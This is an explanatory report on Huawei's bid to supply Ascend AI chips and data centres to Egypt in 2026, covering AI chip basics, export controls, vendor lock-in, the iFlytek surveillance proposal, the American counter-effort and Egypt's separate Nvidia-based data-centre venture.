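# Huawei's bid to supply AI chips to Egypt and the US–China contest over AI infrastructure in the Middle East and Africa

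## What are AI chips, and why do Washington and Beijing care who supplies them?

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, offered to supply Egypt with 2,008 of its Ascend AI processors in response to a government tender. Bloomberg reported the offer in August 2026, along with an effort by the US State Department to assemble a rival American one. The order is small compared with either country's chip production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that Huawei would produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia, the American market leader, roughly 6 million. The State Department is interested because of what tends to follow a chip purchase, and because of what Washington and Beijing each hope to sell to third countries, meaning countries other than the United States and China that both want as customers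 or partners for AI.

### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, the chip multiplies numbers representing the text so far by those weights and adds up the results. As a rule of thumb, this takes two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the work.) Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so an AI chip can do thousands of them at once and finish far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does a few at a time.

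Graphics chips already worked this way, because drawing a video game also requires many small calculations at once. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) describes how Nvidia, which once mainly supplied the games industry, made its graphics processing units (GPUs) the standard equipment of AI data centres. Google and Amazon have designed their own accelerators. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them.

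To train a model, developers search for good weights by feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts the next token, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating. This takes about six operations per weight per token, compared with two to run the model, and the text runs to trillions of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that sustains about 400 trillion operations a second on such work, would need about 475 years, while ten thousand would need about 17 days if no time were lost to coordination.

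Chips training a model together have to exchange results after each round of adjustments before the next can start, so a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. Engineers therefore build clusters of thousands of chips on a fast network, with software that divides the work among them. A decade ago, a handful of GPUs was enough to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Somala and Bye write that the job now takes tens of thousands of AI chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate in *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), about 40% of the increase in computing power per training run came from using more chips, about 33% from running them for longer and about 27% from using better ones.

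Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A single request takes little computation, but popular services receive millions of them, and a large model may not fit on one chip. At one byte per weight, 100 billion weights fill 100 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Operators therefore link chips for inference too, though a useful inference cluster can be far smaller than a training cluster. Inference is also the part of the business that brings in revenue from customers, and it is growing fast (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*). Huawei's 2,008 chips for Egypt are at the smaller end of this scale. They could run existing models and train or adapt modest ones, but they could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

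Chip counts can mislead because one model may do several times the work of another. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, therefore converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the quantity of chips. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications, and a chip with poor software or slow links will fall short of them.

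Chips are the lowest layer of what the industry calls the AI stack. The layers above them are the networking that connects the chips, the software that lets programmers use them, the cloud services that rent them out, the models, and applications such as a tutoring program or a tool for hospitals. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, a Trump administration executive order from July 2025, requires a "full-stack" export package to include a similar list: hardware with storage, cloud services and networking; data pipelines and labelling; models; security measures; and applications for particular uses. A supplier can sell one layer or all of them, and much of the argument over Egypt is about whether selling the chips helps to sell the other layers.

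### Nvidia, AMD and Huawei

Nvidia dominates the world market for AI chips. Koh, writing in November 2026, cites industry estimates that give it around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips used in training and inference. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published the same day, puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Both figures could be right, because Google and Amazon have put large numbers of their own chips into their own data centres. A tally of all computing power would include those chips, but a tally of the chip market might not.

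Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is Nvidia's most direct American competitor in GPUs of this class. Its chips had begun to win customers before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the autumn of 2026, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. A government that wants American hardware therefore has some choice of vendor, though the same export rules apply to all of the vendors.

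Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and chips, and Somala and Bye describe it as China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend family sells mainly inside China, where American export controls have kept Nvidia's best products out. The market researcher IDC put Nvidia at 34% of China's data-centre accelerator market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The gap is much wider worldwide, where Somala and Bye expect Huawei's 2026 output to provide about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's. Koh reports that a Huawei official said in September that a coming flagship, the Ascend 960DT, was meant to run every AI model in China and beyond.

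Customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Many of them are only starting to buy. A supplier that wins customers there early gains little revenue at first, but is attracted by the later orders.

### Licences and lock-in

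An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles licences for AI chips. The seller's application describes the product, the buyer and the intended use, and the bureau grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. American jurisdiction can follow the product abroad, so a company in a third country may need permission to pass on a chip it bought legally. Washington focused on hardware for a practical reason. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argued that general-purpose AI software and data are poor targets for controls, which leaves the hardware that modern AI needs.

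The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence, including many products that could otherwise be exported without one. Huawei has been on it since 2019. The listing restricts Huawei's access to American components and design software and, through later extensions of the rules, to chips that foreign factories make with American tools. It does not by itself forbid anyone to buy from Huawei, so an Egyptian ministry that signed a contract for Ascend chips would not break US law merely because Huawei is on the list. However, a separate Commerce Department notice in May 2025 warned that using certain Ascend chips without US permission might break export rules.

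Buyers also find it hard to switch suppliers once the chips are in place, a problem usually called lock-in. A chip needs software that translates a programmer's instructions into its own operations, and each maker has its own. Nvidia's is CUDA, a toolkit of ready-made code that spares developers from writing complex functions from scratch. Koh explains that a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, so moving to a rival's hardware is a nuisance even when the rival is cheaper or faster. The same applies to anyone who builds on CANN, the toolkit for Ascend chips. Staff also learn one system, and the data centre's network suits one maker's servers, so the easiest way to expand is to buy more from the same maker.

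Switching is harder for some buyers than for others. A laboratory with years of its own low-level code faces a long rewrite, while an agency that only wants to run a downloaded model has much less to do, provided somebody has already adapted that model to the chip. This work is under way for Chinese hardware. According to Koh, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and Huawei plan to develop programming tools for Ascend together. In a 2026 analysis, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noted growing interest in running models on Chinese chips, and also that a mismatch between model and hardware affects performance. For now, lock-in mostly protects Nvidia because so many engineers learned to program with CUDA. A country that is only beginning to build AI data centres has less CUDA code to abandon, which makes it a better prospect for Huawei than a country with many Nvidia chips and gives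 Washington a reason to supply it first.

### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration's executive order of July 2025 made it US policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" by supporting the spread of American ones. Its purpose clause includes the wish to "secure our continued technological dominance". The order does not mention China, but Trump has done so openly. In September 2026 he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it so, then added, "Whoever wins AI wins." CNN's *Trump won't put the brakes on AI* (2026) sets that comment beside a speech that Xi Jinping gave the next day.

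The order also directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose full-stack packages for named countries or regions, and makes the Secretary of State responsible for a single strategy to promote them. Selected packages can receive federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies, but they must still comply with American export controls. The US government is therefore trying both to sell AI chips abroad and to restrict who gets them, and both policies apply to countries like Egypt.

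Beijing calls for cooperation on AI. In India, Xi told leaders of developing countries that governments should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and repeated a proposal for a global pact on AI governance without giving details of how it would work. Two months earlier, he had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), it has recruited 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Trump formed its American counterpart, Pax Silica, in 2025 to reduce reliance on China in AI supply chains. That alliance includes over two dozen countries and the European Union.

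In these statements, Xi is mainly offering access to open models, which anyone can download, alter and run without paying fees to an American firm. According to CNN, export controls and smaller capital markets pushed Chinese developers towards open models as a way to compete with richer American rivals. But Eric Olander, editor of the China-Global South Project, a research group, told CNN that a cheap Chinese model may be more useful to a developer in a poorer country than a slightly better one that requires a costly subscription and a foreign cloud provider.

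### Chips, cloud services and models

Open AI models run on whatever hardware their users have, so the growing use of Chinese models is not evidence that Huawei is selling chips or that Chinese AI in general is succeeding. CNN reports that Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, rose from under 15% to over 54% in the year to September 2026. The rise is steep, though it covers only one marketplace. American companies such as Airbnb and Shopify have also adopted Chinese models.

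Countries can also get AI computing power through cloud services. Customers rent it by the hour without owning any chips, and may not know which make they are using or in which country. American companies have a very strong position in this market. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, although they keep much of it for their own use. A government can therefore depend on American suppliers without importing any hardware.

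Chips and models can therefore come from different countries. An Egyptian data centre could run DeepSeek's models on Nvidia chips, or an open American model on Huawei's. Olander sees one way China might benefit from combining its models and hardware. The model developers may earn little, he said, while Huawei, ZTE and others that sell the equipment and services around the models "may do very well". The bid for 2,008 chips in Egypt is one test of that forecast.

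The bid raises the question of whether Huawei can sell AI chips in any quantity outside China. It also raises the question of whether American efforts to limit the spread of Chinese AI technology are working, or whether Huawei would have struggled abroad without them. One tender is not enough to answer either question, because the other countries the United States and China have courted, including the Gulf states, Kenya and Malaysia, differ from Egypt in wealth, ties to Washington and how much Chinese equipment they already own.

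## What did Huawei offer Egypt?

In response to a tender, Huawei proposed to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and equip them with its own Ascend chips. Almost everything outsiders know about the bid comes from Mackenzie Hawkins's Bloomberg report of 26 August 2026, which drew on documents she had reviewed and on people familiar with the matter. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah published a long Arabic version that day, *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* ("Huawei offers to build AI centres for Egypt, and Washington moves"), and The Next Web retold the story in English in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*.

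### The chips and the timetable

Huawei offered Egypt the 2,008 chips reported in headlines. Of these, 1,408 would be from the Ascend 950 series, its most advanced, and would go into a cloud for training AI models. The other 600 would go into two inference clusters. Huawei left open whether those 600 would be 950-series chips or the older 910B.

How much computing power Egypt would get depends on which chips Huawei supplies. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, 2,008 950DT chips would roughly match a few hundred of the most powerful Nvidia chips on sale, by the usual measures for training. The equivalent would be lower if Huawei supplied 910Bs for the inference clusters. The 950DT ranks above the 910C, which was so scarce a year earlier that Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best chips.

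In the documents, Huawei set out a 12-month plan for building the infrastructure. In *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips*, the trade site MEA Tech Watch interprets the offer as including the data-centre facilities as well as the processors, which fits Bloomberg's description. In Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*, Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, described the project as a first step that could support medium-sized government and business applications.

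### What iFlytek would add

Bloomberg said the centres were intended for military use, surveillance and other parts of the public sector. The surveillance plans are the most detailed and involve Huawei's bid partner iFlytek, a Chinese company that sells speech and surveillance technology. Like Huawei, iFlytek has been on the Entity List since 2019, though for different stated reasons. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, a consultant's commentary, links iFlytek's listing to Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where the authorities have kept Uyghurs under mass surveillance.

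In a 102-page presentation, the two companies offered to recognise vehicles and individuals using a national population database. They also offered what they called situation awareness, on a platform that would give officials a "one screen panoramic view of the city".

Recognition systems generally use a camera to record a number plate or a face, and a model to turn the plate into a string of characters or the face into a list of numbers. The software then searches a database for the closest entry and returns the name attached to it. If the database is a police watch list, most passers-by remain anonymous because the list holds only suspects. A population database covers nearly everyone, so an operator who can search it can also identify people whom nobody suspects of anything. With feeds from a whole city on one screen, the operator might also follow a person or a car from one district to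 the next.

The reporting does not specify whether the Egyptian system would recognise people by their faces, voices or some other trait. Such matching is inference, so the two smaller clusters would suit it, but Bloomberg did not link iFlytek's software to particular chips.

One slide in the presentation showed the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, among examples of "basic video applications". The companies were apparently citing Chinese police work as a reference. The slide is not evidence that the ministry is involved in the Egyptian project.

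The sales presentation also doesn't establish what Egypt wanted. Egypt may have asked for everything in it, or Huawei and iFlytek may have added the population-database search in the hope that officials would like it. Only the tender specification could settle this, and it does not appear to be public.

### Documents, unnamed people and guesswork

The chip counts have the best support, because Bloomberg got them from both documents and people. The 12-month plan comes from the documents, and the police insignia comes from the presentation. Alhurra attributes the military purpose to documents and unnamed people together, so readers cannot tell whether Huawei wrote it down or someone described it to a reporter.

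Other parts of the story come only from unnamed sources. People who asked for anonymity because the talks were confidential told Bloomberg that the State Department had contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. One person who knows Huawei's approach said its strategy in Africa and elsewhere largely follows Beijing's diplomatic relations with each country.

Huawei and Microsoft declined to comment, and Egypt's foreign ministry, iFlytek, Nvidia and AMD did not respond. A State Department spokesperson said that Egypt was "one of dozens of countries with whom we are speaking" about American AI, which confirms American talks with Cairo but not Huawei's bid. Still, there is little reason to doubt that Huawei made the offer, because the figures are specific and Bloomberg had two kinds of source for them. It is much less certain what Egypt wanted from the offer.

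Later accounts all cite or repeat Bloomberg's report, so they add no independent confirmation, though they often sound more definite. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, wrote that a tender document in Cairo had revealed the bid, but buyers issue tender documents, and Bloomberg did not describe its documents that way. Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) recast the inference clusters as a system "designed to control AI models as they are developed". theCUBE Research called Egypt the first country to receive bids from both superpowers, but its commentary describes the American counter-offer only as outreach to three companies.

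The same commentary makes other claims that go well beyond the reported facts. It says that neither bidder would restrict how Egypt used the technology, that Huawei and iFlytek would operate the system themselves, and that Huawei had priced its offer in a currency Egypt could easily obtain. But Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what an American offer would contain or whether Washington would limit any uses, and Egypt has not disclosed the value of Huawei's offer. The claims may be reasonable guesses, given Huawei's record elsewhere and Egypt's heavy foreign debt. The commentator also has a commercial interest, since he offers "sovereignty assessments" to organisations considering such deals.

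Azzam was more cautious. He told Alhurra that the computing capacity of the 2,008 chips could support healthcare, education, agriculture, manufacturing and energy, but he did not present these uses as Egypt's plans.

### The missing tender

Press coverage of the bid does not identify the body that issued the tender or give its budget. Alhurra, which the US government has long financed, called the project "formally a tender for computing equipment and services". It wrote on the eve of Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo at the start of September that Egypt had not chosen a supplier and had not disclosed the value of Huawei's offer or a date for its decision. Even Business Today Egypt, which covers the country's economy, relied on Bloomberg and quoted no Egyptian official.

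Knowing the buyer would help show what the chips are for. A tender from the interior or defence ministry would suggest that they are mainly for policing or military work, while one from the communications ministry would fit a general government cloud, with surveillance as one use among several. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) describes the communications minister, Raafat Hindi, meeting a group of American data-centre developers after Xi left. The meeting suggests that his ministry handles such projects, though it does not prove that he issued this tender.

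Egypt's public statements during the visit were general. Xi and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, agreed in a joint statement on 2 September to expand cooperation in cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors, cybersecurity and several other fields. Financial News' *U.S.-China Showdown Over Egypt Data Center* (2026) said this could strengthen Huawei's bid, but the passage it quotes doesn't name a supplier or commit Egypt to a purchase. In mid-September, Lee still described Huawei's part as a bid and reported that Egypt had meanwhile announced a large data centre with Nvidia technology.

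### Why "trial" is the wrong word

People sometimes call the episode a trial or test of Huawei's chips, but this doesn't mean that anyone in Egypt has switched one on. The wording probably comes from Bloomberg, which used it figuratively. In the version Al-Eqtisadiah printed, the outcome of the contest would test Huawei's chips, the Trump administration's new semiconductor diplomacy and Egypt's ability to balance two diverging technology systems. A subheading describes Egypt as testing world demand for Huawei's chips. The news digest AInauten called the case a test run for American diplomacy, and MEA Tech Watch wrote that Egypt "could become" a major overseas test for Ascend.

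The Egyptian government reportedly asked for offers and received one from Huawei. That is well short of an ordinary trial, in which engineers install some chips, run the customer's models on them and measure speed, errors and reliability before the customer commits to a larger order. Egypt would still have to select Huawei and sign a contract, and Huawei would have to ship and install the chips. Even if Egypt had signed on the day of Bloomberg's report, Huawei's schedule would have put completion in August 2027.

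The word also understates what Egypt would be taking on. A customer can usually end a trial cheaply and return the equipment. Huawei was offering complete data centres running iFlytek's applications, which Egyptian agencies might depend on for years. Although theCUBE Research makes guesses elsewhere, it is right that Egypt issued a tender and did not set out to become a testing ground.

Ascend chips could in principle be running in Egypt for some other reason. Huawei opened a cloud region (a set of local data centres from which it rents out computing) in Cairo in 2024 and announced plans to invest $300 million in the country over five years. It held an AI data-centre summit in Egypt in spring 2026. There it released a reference design for such centres in North Africa, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026), which was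 based on a press release. iAfrica reported that a Huawei marketing director predicted SuperPoDs, the company's large groups of linked AI chips, would become popular for AI data centres.

Huawei was therefore promoting its AI hardware in Egypt months before Bloomberg's report. This does not prove that any Ascend chips were in the country, because a cloud region can run on ordinary processors and Huawei could promote the chips at a summit without bringing any. If Huawei does have Ascend chips in its Cairo cloud, they belong to the company, and their presence would not mean that the Egyptian government had tested them.

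### The "first known export"

Bloomberg wrote that the project could become the first known export deal for Ascend chips, after more than a year of attempts. In 2025 it had reported that Huawei did not appear to have completed any such deals. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* describes an early attempt in which Huawei offered 910B chips, probably in the low thousands, to potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but finalised no deal.

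The claim therefore depends on reporters looking for a completed sale and finding none. That is fairly good evidence about large government orders, which involve many officials and suppliers and attract Washington's attention, but weaker evidence about small private sales. Huawei could also install Ascend chips in its own data centres abroad without selling them, and it is unclear whether Bloomberg would count that as an export.

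Other outlets have changed the claim slightly. Business Today Egypt calls the project Huawei's first "major" export deal for its advanced AI chips. Adeli, citing Al Jazeera, refers to the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascend processors. If Huawei had already sold a few older 910Bs abroad, Bloomberg's version would be wrong, but either of these could still be true.

Malaysia's case is a reason to be cautious about any such claim to be first. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced plans to deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI servers by 2026 and said that Malaysia would be the first country to use Ascend servers on a national scale. Her office then withdrew the statement without explanation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025).

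*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei again, this time for a $494 million national AI project. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, and the chips under consideration were 910Cs. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* called this the first known case of a foreign government opting for Chinese accelerators over American technology, although Malaysia had not yet decided. If Malaysia buys and receives the chips before Egypt completes any purchase, the first known export will be to Malaysia.

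## How did Washington respond, and what has Egypt decided?

The State Department began looking for an American alternative when the Trump administration learned of Huawei's bid. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that American companies had submitted a bid or that Egypt had awarded the contract. In the meantime, Egypt had signed a technology memorandum with China, and its communications minister had announced a $1 billion data centre that is to use Nvidia's chips. Some coverage treated the data centre as the outcome of the contest with Huawei, but it was probably a separate venture.

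### The American consortium

American officials reportedly approached Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and possibly others about forming a consortium. The choice of companies suggests a package of chips and cloud services, since Microsoft could run a cloud on either chipmaker's processors. A bid would also need someone to own the buildings, pay for the hardware before revenue came in and answer to the Egyptian buyer. It is not known whether the companies discussed these roles. Bloomberg's report, in the version Al-Eqtisadiah printed, qualified its mention of the American offer with "if any".

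The State Department's public statement was even vaguer. The spokesperson called Egypt one of dozens of countries in talks and said the United States was ready to help countries develop and deploy AI in ways that respected their sovereignty.

American AI companies had not traditionally seen Egypt as a target market, and the administration's AI diplomacy had concentrated on richer countries in the region. Bloomberg took the speed of Washington's response as a sign of how concerned it was about Chinese AI equipment spreading abroad. That seems fair, although a few calls to chipmakers are weaker evidence of commitment than a financed bid.

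Washington also had some legal leverage, because shipments of AI chips to Egypt have needed American approval since 2023. The administration could use export licences to set conditions on any Nvidia or AMD chips in the offer. Its only legal leverage over Huawei's chips was its warning that using some of them might break American rules, and Bloomberg could not establish whether officials had raised that warning in Cairo. If the Egyptian buyer really wanted the system for military use and surveillance, strict conditions on American chips would make Huawei's offer more attractive.

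Within two weeks, much of the coverage was describing the possible US offer as an actual one. A story by the French news agency AFP, published in Estado de Minas as *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), reported that Huawei's proposal had led Washington to present a competing one. Lee, in Alhurra, also wrote that Washington had responded with a rival offer. Neither account gives a bidder, a price or a filing date, so both were probably condensing Bloomberg's report without adding new information. Bloomberg had suggested that this might be the first time the United States and China competed directly for the same government AI data-centre tender, but that would only be true if an American bid was submitted.

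### Xi Jinping in Cairo

Xi arrived in Egypt on 1 September, six days after Bloomberg's report, for his first visit in ten years. The trip had other purposes, including the 70th anniversary of diplomatic relations, and most of the resulting texts deal with trade, manufacturing, the Nile and Gaza. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, counted 25 agreements covering economic, trade, technology, security and military ties.

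The two presidents issued a 21-point joint statement, published in English as the Egyptian Presidency's *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026). It mentions AI by name twice. In the fifth point, the presidents encouraged companies from both countries to start joint projects in AI, renewable energy, digital transformation and local manufacturing. In the fourteenth, Egypt commended China's launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization but did not commit to joining. The passage on data centres and semiconductors that Financial News thought might help Huawei is in the sixth point, among plans for electric cars, shipbuilding and desalination.

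The communiqué does not mention Huawei, Ascend chips or the tender. Its section on law enforcement covers organised crime, extradition and counterterrorism but does not mention surveillance technology. The presidents welcomed a larger currency-swap agreement and agreed to encourage payment in local currencies, which could indirectly help a Chinese supplier by making it easier for Egypt to pay for equipment without spending dollars. The Chinese side also praised Egypt's "principle of strategic balance", which suggests that Beijing did not expect Cairo to choose one side.

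Egypt and China also signed a document on technology, which the two governments describe differently. Business Today Egypt's *Egypt & China sign 5 agreements to expand strategic cooperation* (2026) reports that the presidents watched officials sign five documents, including one on information technology between Egypt's communications ministry and China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The list in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a document on artificial intelligence but none on information technology. The other subjects on the two lists match fairly well, so these are very likely the same memorandum under two names.

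AFP, by contrast, reported a week later that the presidents had promised to cooperate on AI but had not signed an agreement. The agency may have meant a commercial contract, or it may have relied on the Egyptian list, which has no item with AI in its title. The memorandum is between two government bodies, and such documents normally record the parties' intentions without committing either of them to buy anything.

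Officials signed more than 20 further documents on the sidelines of the visit. *Egypt and China take united stance on Nile water, Palestine and Taiwan* (Tabikha, 2026) lists the digital economy, telecoms and technology transfer among their subjects. Neither government's account names the documents individually, so one could conceivably involve Huawei. But Xi would have had good reason to announce a contract for the first known export of Ascend chips in person, and he didn't announce one. The visit improved the political setting for Huawei's bid but didn't advance the bid itself. Adeli, writing on 6 September, still treated the contest as open.

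### The Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy data centre

Two days later, on Tuesday 8 September, three companies signed agreements in Cairo to set up a joint venture called Africa Data Centers Egypt. Tanner reported in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* that its projects would include the country's first "sovereign" AI data centre, equipped with Nvidia GPUs. A sovereign AI data centre is presented as keeping a country's data and computing under that country's jurisdiction, whoever made the chips. Hindi, the communications minister, announced the project the next day.

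*Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) describes how the three companies will divide the work. Vodafone Business, the telecoms group's arm for corporate customers, will provide cloud services and bring in clients. Cassava Technologies, an African digital infrastructure company, will operate the data centres and manage the relationship with Nvidia. Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian engineering company, will handle construction and power, including substations, cables and transmission links.

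The site is to start with 20 megawatts (MW) of capacity for the first three years and grow to 200 MW. Egypt's communications ministry put the investment at about $1 billion, and AFP reported that the first stage would cost $200 million. The partners expect up to 200 direct jobs and about 2,000 indirect ones. Africa has 360 MW of active data-centre capacity, according to Africa Data Centres Association figures cited by Williams. The first stage would equal about 5.6% of that total, and the full project more than half.

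The venture will rent out processors by the hour, a business the industry calls GPU-as-a-Service. Its intended customers include both businesses and government entities, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*. "AI factory" is Nvidia's preferred name for an AI data centre. The companies launched a partnership in September, but headlines about a launch, including that of the partners' press release, Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt's First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, could give the impression that the machines were running.

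Two reports in November gave more detail about the funding. McLeod (2026), in *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt*, reported that Vodafone Egypt would own about 30% of the venture. TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026) described Vodafone Egypt as a co-investor with the other two companies. Vodafone Egypt belongs to Vodacom, the South African operator that Britain's Vodafone controls. The project is more solid than a memorandum because a listed telecoms group has publicly taken a share of it, but this does not show that the partners have raised the full $1 billion.

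In early December 2026 the project was best described as a signed agreement with named investors. Williams found no publicly reported construction milestones or customer contracts as of 7 November, and recommended watching for building permits, a grid connection and the first customers. Electricity may be the hardest part, since Egypt has struggled with shortages for years and an AI data centre can draw up to five times as much power as a conventional one. Nvidia's chips would also need American export approval before they could go to the venture.

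### What $1 billion would buy

The published price looks far too low for 200 MW of working AI capacity. A data centre's capacity in megawatts is the most electricity it can draw, which roughly limits how many chips it can run. An Nvidia H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself, and about 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 20 MW could support about 13,000 H100s and 200 MW about 130,000.

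At $25,000 each, which is towards the low end for such chips, 13,000 would cost about $330 million and 130,000 about $3.3 billion. As a rule of thumb, buildings, power equipment and cooling add around $10 million per megawatt, perhaps less where labour is cheap. That would be about $200 million for the 20 MW first stage and $2 billion for the whole 200 MW site. With chips included, the first stage would cost about $530 million and the whole site $5.3 billion. Nvidia's newer chips use more power each but also cost more, so they would not lower the total much.

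The estimate is crude, and a large buyer might get better prices. But the announced $1 billion is less than a fifth of the estimate and would not cover the buildings for 200 MW. The two published figures are also hard to reconcile. If the first 20 MW costs $200 million, or $10 million per megawatt, the other 180 MW would have to cost about $4.4 million per megawatt. Later stages often cost less because they share land and grid connections with the first, but rarely that much less, and sharing these does not make the chips cheaper.

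The $200 million for the first stage matches the usual cost of a 20 MW building without chips. Perhaps the partners plan to add chips gradually, or to have Cassava, customers or lenders pay for them separately. The $1 billion could also be the ministry's estimate for several early stages, which journalists then attached to the 200 MW target. That would be enough to build and fill the 20 MW stage, with several hundred million dollars left for expansion. Until the partners publish a budget, it is safer to think of this as a 20 MW project that they hope to expand to 200 MW.

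Even the first stage would be much bigger than what Huawei proposed. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 2,008 chips would need about 3 MW.

### A memorandum with Nvidia and a $750 million plan

*Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 September that Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding directly with Nvidia, covering AI, computing, digital skills and start-ups. The memorandum had not yet been signed, and it would state intentions rather than order chips. It would still give Nvidia an ongoing relationship with the ministry, and training Egyptian engineers on Nvidia's tools would make it harder for Egypt to switch suppliers.

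Another project appeared in November. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (2026) reported that Aedan Looking Glass, an American technology company, and Magnom Properties were developing an AI data centre in the New Administrative Capital, the city Egypt has built east of Cairo to house its government. Although the headline refers to "US firms", the article describes Magnom as a Saudi-backed developer. By the same rough arithmetic as before, $750 million would pay for somewhat less than 30 MW of equipped capacity.

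This project is at an earlier stage than the Vodafone venture. The two companies have announced a partnership and named a price and a city, but that does not show that they have financed the project or begun to build. Property developers announce many large schemes in the New Administrative Capital, and a data centre also needs customers and a power supply before lenders are likely to take it seriously.

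### Did any of these projects answer the tender?

Nothing published links the Vodafone venture to the tender that Huawei bid for, and the venture's structure suggests they are separate. Huawei offered to build centres for the Egyptian state, with iFlytek's surveillance software included. In the Vodafone venture, private shareholders own the site and sell computing to whoever wants it. Neither AMD nor Microsoft has a reported part in it, and Nvidia is involved as a supplier.

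The timing also makes a connection unlikely. The signing in Cairo came only 13 days after Bloomberg's report. The State Department had known of Huawei's bid for somewhat longer, but three companies would normally need months to agree on shareholdings, a site and who does what. The partners had probably been negotiating well before Washington became interested, although the publicity may have encouraged the minister to announce the agreement with some fanfare.

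Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026), a version of Bloomberg's story with the Dutch agency ANP, places the new data centre beside Huawei's bid and Washington's efforts to promote an American alternative. It describes a rivalry between the two powers but does not state that Egypt had chosen a winner or present the data centre as the outcome of the tender. Bloomberg knew more about the tender than any other news outlet, and would surely have led with the result if the agreement had settled it.

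The Nvidia memorandum covers general cooperation, so it is not a bid either. The Aedan and Magnom scheme looks like a private development, though less is known about it. The American data-centre developers Hindi met after Xi left might have been an offshoot of the consortium the State Department wanted, but Lee's account does not link them to Nvidia, AMD or Microsoft.

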